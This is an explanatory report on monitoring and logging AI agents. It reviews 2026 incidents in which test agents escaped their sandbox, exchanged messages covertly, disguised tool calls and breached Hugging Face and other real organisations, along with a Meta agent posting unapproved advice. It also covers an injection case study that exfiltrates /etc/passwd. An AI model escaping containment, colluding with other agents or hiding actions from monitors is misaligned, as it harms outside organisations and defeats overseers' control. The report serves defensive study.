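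In an agent, the language model is part of the core, because it decides which text to treat as an instruction and which actions to take. Christodorescu and colleagues identify three problems with this. A model that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still accepts 1% of them. Nobody can prove mathematically that a model will always follow a policy, as engineers can for some conventional components. Attackers can also search automatically for harmless-looking inputs that make the model break the policy. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts against the 99% model would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a systematic search should do better. The researchers doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a core.

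Attackers also exploit bugs in conventional trusted cores such as operating systems, but programmers can usually reproduce such a bug and then remove it. Training a model to refuse one malicious request only makes similar requests less likely to succeed. A more basic problem is that attackers should, by definition, be unable to influence a trusted core, but an agent's model has to read emails and web pages written by strangers to do its work.

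One response is to leave the model outside the core and check its actions at a fixed point. This works well on Android phones, where an app must request the user's location from the operating system. The request identifies the app and the data requested, which is enough to apply the user's choice. Christodorescu and colleagues call the equivalent boundary for agents "fuzzy" because the information needed to apply a rule may be unavailable at the point where a system could enforce it.

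In the renewal task, a check at the database could count the records and block an export of 40,000. It couldn't establish whether the employee needed them, because the query comes from the reporting firm's account. A check on the laptop could compare her request with the tool call, but the call might contain only the words "find renewals", which the reporting firm's server then turns into a database query. Neither check has both the request and its effect, so one of them would have to receive information from the other organisation. Tran and colleagues similarly criticise defences built into individual agents because they can't follow data once it has passed to another agent, tool or service.

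### Cloud systems also change

Much of this would be familiar to a team that runs cloud software. Cloud platforms start and stop copies of a program within minutes as demand changes. Companies that use microservices, small programs that call one another over a network, may release new versions several times a day. These programs normally use service accounts, so a database log often records the program rather than the customer who caused the query. They also depend on outside services, which their owners can change. Tran and colleagues argue that network engineers have spent decades securing communication between mutually untrusted components, and that many of the mechanisms agents need already exist.

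Conventional software also has changing parts and missing names, so the more important difference is who chooses the connections. A programmer decides that a billing service may call the payment service and the customer database. Even if the platform replaces every copy of the billing service overnight, the new copies make the same kinds of call, and a security team can list them from the code and settings before the service runs. An agent's model chooses among the available tools during the task. If one of those tools is a browser or a command line, nobody can list in advance everything the agent might contact.

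This difference is a matter of degree. An agent with five fixed, narrow-purpose tools has almost as limited a set of connections as a microservice. However, general-purpose tools, such as those for browsing the web or running any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's study.

Software that loads new code while it runs is a closer comparison than microservices. A web page can load scripts from other companies each time someone opens it, which has caused security problems for years. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that browsers have two protections that agents lack. A browser can usually tell where a script came from by its web address, and it prevents the script from reading data that belongs to other sites. The website's owner also chooses which scripts to include. With an agent, the source of an instruction is often hard to establish, nothing reliably confines the instruction's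 influence within the model, and users expect the agent to find some of its instructions itself.

Text from outsiders can also redirect ordinary programs. In one well-known kind of attack, a user gives an image-fetching service the web address of a private machine that the user can't reach directly, and the service connects to it. Programmers treat this as a flaw and fix it by restricting the addresses. An agent can't avoid the problem in the same way, because it is supposed to let what it reads affect what it does next. When a billing service makes a new connection, the security team can reasonably look for a new release, a fault or an attack, but an agent may make a new connection just because it read a different web page.

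## Do real incidents support this explanation?

Several companies reported incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exposed data or broke into computer systems. The reports include enough dates to show how long it took someone to notice each incident. They also help separate the difficulties specific to agents from ordinary security failings, such as a misconfigured network or an alert that nobody acted on.

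The largest incident began during a test in which OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access, but some of them got out through a service that supplied software packages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them used an internal research model, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same month, the research organisation METR examined the agents' conduct in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hugging Face gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

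Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers breaches during similar tests of Claude models. The details of an incident at Meta come from press reports.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | What revealed it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from an internal Meta agent led to the exposure of company and user data | March, for nearly two hours | Unknown | Unknown | March |
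| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Transcripts of the tests | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents exchanged messages and took over a service on OpenAI's research network | May to early July | OpenAI staff, around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Staff observation, an alert about network scanning, and an outage | August |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | Security telemetry at Hugging Face; stolen credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files | 16 July (Hugging Face) and 21 July (OpenAI) |

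### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In mid-May, agents that were meant to work separately began leaving notes for one another in the package service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the team did about it.

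On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open services. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents then made so many requests that the service failed late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found that agents had gained administrator control. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board at that point, or understand why the communication between agents mattered. Agents had internet access again by 8 July.

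Missing context could explain the decision in June. A cybersecurity test normally contains attacks, so an alert about scanning may look like a sign that the test is working. The same alert from an accountant's laptop would be much more alarming. But the responders already knew that agents were communicating through a service meant for software packages and using it to move around the network, and that neither activity was part of the assigned task. This context favours the interpretation in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS.

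Varying behaviour is harder to blame, because the monitoring tool did raise an alert. The agents varied in what they did. METR found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched joined the main message board. But some of this variation was predictable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If a security team had known which tasks seemed impossible, it could have watched the agents working on them more closely.

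The system boundary was also unclear. OpenAI treated the package service as a source of software, while the agents used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet. This was partly an ordinary permissions problem, because many test runs shared one credential for the service. But the agents also exploited software flaws that the developer didn't know about and a permissions review wouldn't have found.

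OpenAI had a monitor that read agents' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research tests. The company has since revised and expanded the monitor, and estimates in hindsight that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Even then, the alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, which the on-call staff declined to do in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

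The public record doesn't make clear why the staff let the test continue. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation process.

### Two companies, one attack

Hugging Face detected the attack from its own security telemetry. A language model separated the signals from routine noise, and a combination of signals pointed to an intrusion. The company announced on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack earlier that week, after the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests the weekend slowed the response, although the announcement doesn't give the time of the first alert.

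Hugging Face could tell that an automated system had attacked it, but didn't know which model was behind the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Agents had caused it by attacking OpenAI's own network, separately from the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The alert therefore led OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach, nine days after the breach began.

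This is the best evidence in these incidents that unclear boundaries delay an investigation, because neither company could explain the attack from its own records. But human attackers are hard to trace too, and it is unclear when Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's server. If it had the name by 16 July, a phone call might have connected the two investigations sooner.

Better records didn't entirely settle what the agents were trying to do. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts, which include the model's written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions. If investigators who have the agents' written reasoning can differ on this, a monitor that records only network connections has little chance of identifying their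 purpose.

METR and OpenAI also differ on how reliable the records are. METR found that agents had disguised some of their tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. These statements may refer to different logs. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm its claims.

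### Transcripts that nobody had read

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, Anthropic began on 23 July to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some of the evidence had existed for about three months by then. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity.

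In these tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

Attacking a company was therefore the right action if the company was fictional but harmful if it was real. One fictional company had the same name as a real website. A monitor that saw only the tool calls would have had trouble telling real companies from fictional ones. But these machines were not meant to connect to the internet at all, so a rule against any outside connection could have raised an alert without determining whether the company was real or what the model was trying to do.

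The ordinary explanation is stronger here. Anthropic says that checking internet access, monitoring the logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner. The arrangement with Irregular made the misconfiguration easier to miss, but companies have similar misunderstandings with suppliers of conventional software.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be wrong, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The differences would matter to anyone building a baseline, but they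 can't explain why these incidents went unnoticed, because nobody was watching the logs as the tests ran.

One conventional defence did work, though too late to prevent harm. The public package repository PyPI automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. It isn't public what logs the affected organisations kept, so they may have lacked the evidence or not looked at it.

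### Bad advice at Meta

In March, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without approval, and another employee followed the advice. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, unauthorised employees could then access sensitive data for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said "no user data was mishandled", as quoted in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

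Whether the agent should have posted its answer depended on what the engineer wanted, and the forum's records might not show that. But the post alone didn't expose any data. A longer extract from The Verge's article, posted on Slashdot, reports that the agent took no technical action besides posting, and that a person could have given the same bad advice. If one employee could open sensitive systems to unauthorised colleagues by following a forum post, Meta probably needed better checks on such changes, whoever wrote the post.

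The public accounts don't make clear who discovered the exposure, what revealed it, or whether most of the two hours was spent finding the problem or fixing it. The incident is therefore weak evidence about monitoring in either direction.

### Old weaknesses and human insiders

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that agents mostly expose weaknesses that companies should have fixed already. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks security threats, makes this argument about the Hugging Face breach. The attack combined exposed credentials with software flaws, which is a familiar sequence, and the recommended defences are familiar too. They include isolating systems that run untrusted code, giving accounts as little access as possible, and watching for machine accounts that behave strangely. The security vendor Elastic claims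 that its existing detection rules look for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. That is plausible, but matching rules to a known attack afterwards doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise in ordinary use.

The comparison with employees strengthens the argument. Employees' behaviour also varies, and a download log may not show whether someone who copies a customer list is preparing a mailing or leaving for a competitor. Security teams have dealt with this for decades without knowing what employees intend. With an agent, they can at least keep the instructions it received and often its written reasoning. A sceptic would therefore treat an agent as an insider who needs close supervision, and would spend money on permissions, approvals and staff to answer alerts before buying a new kind of monitor.

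This is a good argument about prevention, because ordinary measures would have stopped the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents earlier or made them less likely to succeed. However, SANS also played down the models' abilities, noting that the strongest solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in benchmarks such as ExploitGym. OpenAI later reported that its models had solved all but 198 of the 898 tasks at least once. SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's initial account as marketing until someone independent corroborated it. METR's investigation has since confirmed that many agents cooperated in the attack.

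### What speed and numbers change

SANS accepts that the speed and autonomy are new. In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An insider acting alone could hardly keep up that pace, and a company that leaves weekend alerts until Monday would not discover such an attack until it had spread.

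Speed doesn't excuse the June decision, though. OpenAI had two weeks between the port-sweep alert and the attack on Hugging Face.

The number of agents matters because they shared what they learned. METR says about 700 took part in the attack. One agent could post a credential or a finding for the rest to use. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July and closed the routes it knew about, agents found a new way to the internet in less than two days. Human criminals have to recruit people to help them, and an employee who misuses a company's systems usually does so alone or with a few others. An employee also normally has a personal account and a manager who can ask questions. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same credential, so the account name alone wasn't enough to tell which agent had done what.

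Agents choose their tools during a run, which makes them harder to monitor because a security team may not foresee that an agent will use a package service to send messages. People also put workplace tools to unexpected uses, but thousands of agents can try many uses at once, and a use that works can spread to the other agents within hours.

Defenders can also use AI agents to work faster. Hugging Face had its own agents analyse the attacker's log and finished in hours a job it would normally expect to take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. A security team that plans to rely on a commercial model in an emergency should test it on real attack logs beforehand.

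### Why these incidents don't give a rate

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices and reports it. Anthropic might not have found its breaches if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own, and other companies may have similar transcripts that they haven't reviewed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

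Public incident lists can also omit details needed to find the cause. The OECD entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that attributes the exposure to the agent's advice and unapproved action but leaves out the employee who followed the advice. Someone counting incidents from such summaries could easily overestimate how often agents expose data directly.

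Apart from the Meta case, the incidents in the table arose in training or tests. In the cybersecurity tests, companies had told agents to attack something and had removed some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. An office agent may therefore be much less likely to attack other systems. But AI companies keep unusually detailed transcripts and employ specialists who can read them, and a company with neither could miss an incident.

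Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This figure covers only one company's particular set of tests, and the review may have missed other harmful runs. It also doesn't show how often detection tools miss harmful runs, because calculating that rate requires the total number of harmful runs, including those nobody has found. A company could estimate the rate for its own tools by planting known harmful runs among ordinary ones and counting how many its security team misses.

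## What can be recorded about an agent, and who holds the records?

In July, Anthropic found breaches dating from April because it had kept its test transcripts. A company that uses agents has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong. It can record from several places, each capturing a different part of an agent's work, and other organisations will hold some of the records it needs.

### Five places to record

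| Recording point | What it sees | What it misses | Who can install it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing inside the application | The request, the model's inputs and outputs, tool calls and results | What a command does after the agent starts it | The agent's developer | Code to write and maintain for each agent framework |
| Gateway in front of models and tools | Text passing to and from the models and tools behind it | Local files and programs; agents that connect directly | The company's network or platform team | An extra stop for every request; an outage halts every agent behind it |
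| Hooks in the agent program | Tool names and arguments, and often results | Programs that a command starts; agents without hooks | The user or an administrator | A short delay at each tool call; separate setup for each product |
| Local session files | The saved conversation, with tool calls and results | Cloud agents, home-made agents that save nothing, deleted sessions | Anyone with access to the user's files | Little computing; a separate reader for each file format |
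| Operating-system kernel | Programs, files and connections; with an extra probe, model traffic | Work on other computers | An administrator of the computer | A few per cent of running time; a large volume of events |

In the earlier price-page example, an employee asked for a layout fix, and the agent also deployed the site because a help page told it to. Tracing inside the application, where the developer adds code that records each step, could capture the employee's request, the text of the help page and the call to deploy. It would show much less of what the deployment program then did. *AgentSight* points out that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of tracing.

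Tracing also takes work to set up. Some agent frameworks have it built in, while others rely on outside tools, according to *AI Agent Observability* from OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for telemetry. To add tracing to a new framework, developers have to find suitable places in the code, match the framework's operations to standard names, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

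A gateway is a server that forwards requests from a company's agents to models and MCP servers. Because an agent usually resends its history to the model at each step, the gateway would also receive the employee's request and the help page. When the agent edited a file or uploaded the site, the gateway would receive only the model's tool call and then whatever result the agent program reported. An employee using a personal account could bypass the gateway unless the company blocked direct connections to model providers.

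Hooks are commands that an agent program runs at set moments, such as before and after each tool call. Several coding agents, including Claude Code, offer them. A hook receives the tool's name and arguments, which are much easier to interpret than the system calls that follow. It can also block a call.

Many coding agents also save each conversation on the user's computer so that the user can resume it later. A security team can copy these session files after an incident, even if nobody planned to record anything. However, an agent normally runs with its user's permissions, so the agent or the user could alter or delete the files first.

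Application tracing, hooks and session files all rely on the agent's own software to report accurately. A gateway or kernel recorder works outside that software, so a security team can use it to check their records. If the kernel recorder shows that a coding agent ran all afternoon but its hooks produced no records, somebody has probably switched the hooks off. OpenTelemetry notes that in monitoring generally, an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

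### A shared vocabulary that keeps changing

Agent records, like other logs in a SIEM, are easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. One span might cover an agent's whole run, with smaller spans inside it for each model request and tool call. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from a gateway vendor, Wang (2026) points out that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to solve this by fixing each field's name and meaning.

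OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the fields by how strongly it wants developers to include them. For a span that covers one run of an agent, they include:

| Field | Status | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation and model provider | Required | Shows that an agent ran and whose model it used |
| Agent's identifier and version, conversation identifier | Required when available | Joins the records of one session |
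| Name of the model that answered | Recommended | Can reveal that the provider switched models |
| Temperature | Recommended | Helps with rerunning the task |
| Messages to and from the model, system prompt | Opt-in | Shows the user's request and what the agent had read |
| Definitions of the available tools | Opt-in | Can reveal that a server's operator rewrote a tool's description |

The fields that would distinguish a requested deployment from an unrequested one are therefore off by default, for good reasons. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and it advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A company could save space by storing each set of definitions once and recording only a short fingerprint of it in every run. But a team that installs standard tracing with its default settings will mostly learn which models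 its agents ran on, how long they took and how many tokens they used.

The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.41 added an operation type for workflows. Version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository, according to the June edition of Datadog's newsletter *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). They still have "Development" status there, and Wang reports that the repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

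Such changes can break a detection rule without causing an error. If a rule searches for "gen_ai.system" and the tracing library switches to the new name, the rule finds nothing. To prevent surprises, OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing libraries to keep the old names unless the user asks for the new ones, so two agents in the same company may use different names for the same field. The security team should record which version each agent uses and test its rules after every upgrade.

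Waiting for a stable version is also risky. Groves (2026), a Datadog engineer, warns in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that a company that adopts one vendor's private field names will have to redo its tracing if it changes vendor.

The MCP conventions could help with investigations that cross company boundaries. They let the agent's software attach a trace identifier to each request, and the MCP server can record that identifier and pass it on. In the earlier contract-renewal example, if the laptop, the reporting firm's server and the database had all logged the same identifier, the firm could have found the suspicious query immediately. Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation produces this data yet. The firm would also have to keep its logs and agree to share them.

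### How AgentSight links a model's words to a computer's actions

A company can record an agent without changing the agent's code. *AgentSight* (August 2025) describes a tool that does this with eBPF, a Linux kernel feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe.

1. **Read the model traffic.** An agent encrypts its messages to a model provider, often with a shared library such as OpenSSL. The tool attaches probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving data, where the text is readable. It also reassembles answers that arrive in small pieces.
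2. **Record the actions.** Further probes report when a program starts, opens a file or connects to another computer. A filter keeps only the events that come from the agent and from programs it started, directly or indirectly.
3. **Link the two records.** The tool looks at process ancestry (whether the agent started the program that acted), time (whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's answer) and arguments (whether a file name, web address or command in the answer reappears in a system call).
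4. **Judge the result.** The tool gives the linked trace to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. That model returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

On Tuesday, the model's answer would have contained the deployment command. A process running that command would have started a fraction of a second later, as a descendant of the agent's process. The intercepted traffic would also have contained the employee's request and the help page, so the second model could have detected that only the help page mentioned a deployment.

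*AgentSight* claims that these links "definitively establish causal relationships" between the agent's intentions and the computer's actions, which is too strong. In the earlier example of a script that exports a contract list every Monday, the computer's scheduler starts the script days after the model's answer, so neither ancestry nor time would connect the export to the agent. When several helper agents work in parallel, two answers may also arrive within the same half second. Even a correct link connects only the answer to the action, so it doesn't show which instruction the model followed.

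The paper also calls the points it monitors tamper-proof, which assumes that nobody gains control of the computer. An agent that gained administrator control of its own machine, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service, could presumably turn off the probes. A program that uses its own encryption code instead of a library the tool supports would need a separate probe.

The researchers measured the tool's effect on speed using Claude Code with a Claude 4 model. They ran each of three tasks three times with the tool and three times without it.

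| Task | Without the tool | With the tool | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The mean slowdown is 2.9%, given in the paper's abstract as less than 3%, although two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. Since agents vary from run to run, the 1.1-second difference on the coding task could be partly chance. The table also leaves out the price of the second model, which analyses the trace separately to avoid delaying the agent. For a company with thousands of runs a day, the second model could easily cost more than the lost time.

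The evidence on detection is much more limited. In the one security test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led to a web page with hidden text instructing the agent to read "/etc/passwd", a list of the computer's user accounts, and send it to an outside server as if this were part of the build. The agent did so. The tool recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated goal.

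This shows that the method can work, but a case study doesn't establish a detection rate. A detector that catches only 5% of attacks would still have that chance of passing a test with a single attack. The paper also reports no set of harmless runs from which to calculate a false-positive rate. The attack was fairly easy to detect, because a fixed rule against sending "/etc/passwd" to an unknown server would have caught it without any knowledge of the agent's task. The unrequested deployment would be a harder test, since it uses the company's normal program and sends files to the company's normal host.

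The other two case studies were about performance. In one, the tool found that an agent using GPT-4o-mini kept repeating the same faulty web search. In the other, it followed six coding agents through 3,153 merged events and found that they sometimes delayed one another by locking the same files. These findings are useful to an operations team but provide no evidence about attacks.

Some of this recording is now available in more mature software. OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF recorder on 30 October 2026. It can extract the contents of calls to OpenAI and Anthropic models without changes to the application, and it has covered MCP traffic since version 0.9.0. It doesn't evaluate what it records, so it does only part of what the research tool does. OpenTelemetry also advises developers to keep tracing inside the application for events that the recorder can't infer. For the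 price page, one such event might be the sales director's approval, which a kernel recorder would capture at most as a change to a database entry.

### Who sees what

Even if a company used all five recording points, it would lack the records that other organisations hold. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish the deployer, which runs an agent and offers it to users, from the providers of the tools the agent uses. The deployer can normally see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. A tool provider sees only the requests to its own service, but knows more about their effects. In the renewal example, the reporting firm knew which database query its server had sent, but the agent's trace contained only the words "find renewals".

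Information about what a coding agent does on a laptop is also split between the deployer and the model provider. The model provider receives the text of the conversation, while the files and programs are on the company's computer. If the employee uses a personal account, the company may have no right to ask the provider for the conversation.

The AI provider may not keep a record of an agent's activity. Chan and colleagues note that some providers offer business customers a service without logging, to protect confidential information, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours when they wrote. Such terms are sensible for a law firm or a hospital, but they leave the customer with the only lasting copy of the record.

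Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measure that would give the various parties more information about agents. They wrote in 2024, when few companies used agents, and they call for more research into the measures' feasibility and side effects before anyone introduces them.

**Agent identifiers** show other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction. An identifier could be a short header on a request to an online service. It might show only that some agent sent the request, or it might identify the particular running copy. It could also link to an "agent card" that describes the agent's underlying model, tools, permissions and goal, and the people or companies responsible for it.

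With such an identifier, the database log in the renewal example would show that an agent made the query, even though it used somebody else's account. At OpenAI, where many test runs shared one credential, investigators could have used separate identifiers to tell which agent did what. But a plain header is easy to copy or leave out. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers for individual agents may need cryptographic proof of where the agent came from.

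The identifiers also work only if agents use them. Tool providers could enforce this. A bank, for instance, could refuse requests from agents without a trusted identifier. An agent could avoid that check by using the bank's ordinary website as a person would. The bank might then ask for proof of human identity, which an agent could forge or steal. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computers could require similar measures from customers who run very large deployments of downloaded models. This requirement would not cover someone running a few agents on their own hardware.

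**Real-time monitoring** means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that the deployer can interrupt it. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out confidential data, because decisions have to be immediate. The deployer might pause a large purchase until the user confirms it, as a bank suspends a card when it suspects fraud. Some problems are visible only across many agents. For example, thousands of agents moving data quickly could overload a service, even if each would be harmless alone.

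A monitor of this kind doesn't need to store what it reads. That is better for privacy, but if the monitor misses an attack and the text is gone, nobody can investigate it later.

**Activity logs** store some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can find the cause of an incident. Chan and colleagues recommend more detailed logs for riskier uses. They also point out that harm may appear long after an agent has stopped, and that a user may start a second agent with the first one's memory. Investigators would then need both agents' logs, and they couldn't connect them unless the second agent's log identified the first.

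### What laws and guidance ask for

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and unplanned major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP.

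These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly beforehand. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision. The logging duty now starts on these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | Recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
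| Systems built into regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but the agents that edit the price page and draft renewal letters probably wouldn't. These articles therefore wouldn't require logging for many of the workplace agents discussed so far.

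The law is also vague about what a log must contain. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. BAUER GROUP mistakenly presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system. The provider of a recruitment agent has to decide which events are relevant, and the article has no rule on whether the log should include full prompts or the results of tool calls.

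Providers must keep only the logs "under their control", which may leave out part of what an agent does. If a recruitment agent searches a database through another company's MCP server, that company's logs are probably outside the provider's control. The provider could then comply fully and still be unable to explain what the search did. A customer can partly fix this by contract, for example by requiring its suppliers to keep a shared trace identifier for the same six months.

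Government guidance on SIEM logs, written for conventional systems, puts EDR data first. That data would capture the programs an agent runs and the connections it makes, but usually not the user's request. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* goes further, recommending that organisations record everything named in its title, partly to detect misuse. It refers readers to NIST publications, but the entry is mostly a list of commercial products and doesn't specify which fields to record or how long to keep the records.

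### How much to keep

Storage is probably the easiest cost to control. An agent usually sends the model its whole history at every step, so a log that stores each input in full will contain the early messages many times. If each of *n* steps adds *d* tokens, the total is:

*d* + 2*d* + … + *nd* = *dn*(*n* + 1)/2

If each of *n* steps adds *d* tokens, storing only the new text takes *dn* tokens, compared with *dn*(*n* + 1)/2 for storing the full input at every step. For a run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, that is 100,000 tokens compared with 2.55 million. At about four bytes per token, a company with 1,000 such runs a day would accumulate roughly 73 gigabytes in six months by storing only the new text, or 1.9 terabytes by storing the full inputs. A large company can afford the disk space for either, but searching the logs would cost more, and some SIEM products charge by volume.

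The shorter log is enough to rebuild each input as long as the agent program only adds to the history. But many programs replace old messages with a summary when the history gets too long, so the log must then include the summary.

Secrets are a more serious problem. If an agent prints a credential file, the keys become part of the model's input and then part of the log. Anyone who can read the log can use them, even without access to the file. A recording system can mask text that looks like a key, and the OpenTelemetry conventions allow tracing libraries to filter or shorten messages. But masking may destroy evidence. In an earlier example, an agent copied cloud keys from a credential file into a project file. If the log showed "[removed]" in place of the keys in both files, an investigator couldn't tell whether they were the same.

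One solution is to replace each secret with a fingerprint, computed with a private key that only the logging system holds. The same secret always gives the same fingerprint, so the investigator could see that a secret had moved without learning what it was. This works only if the logging system recognises the secret. One of the attacks found on GitHub told an agent to encode an access token, which would probably defeat both fingerprinting and ordinary masking.

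Logs also reveal much about the people who use agents. An employee might ask an agent to reword a complaint about a manager or to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of people's work, information about the agents becomes almost equivalent to information about their users, which governments or deployers could abuse for surveillance. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR may treat the logs as personal data.

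Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail each person can see and how many records they can search. A company could let its analysts see tool names, destinations and identifiers for every run, but require a stated reason and a second person's approval before they read the text of a conversation. This would slow an investigation slightly. An automatic detector could still read the text and raise an alert, if the company had decided to allow that and told its employees.

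It is harder to decide how long to keep the text. Deleting it after a week protects employees and limits the damage if somebody steals the log, but an incident may not be discovered for months. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text longer when a run uses powerful tools or confidential data, and to delete it sooner when a run only reads public pages. The company would still lose some evidence, because it can misjudge which tools are risky, as OpenAI did with its package service.

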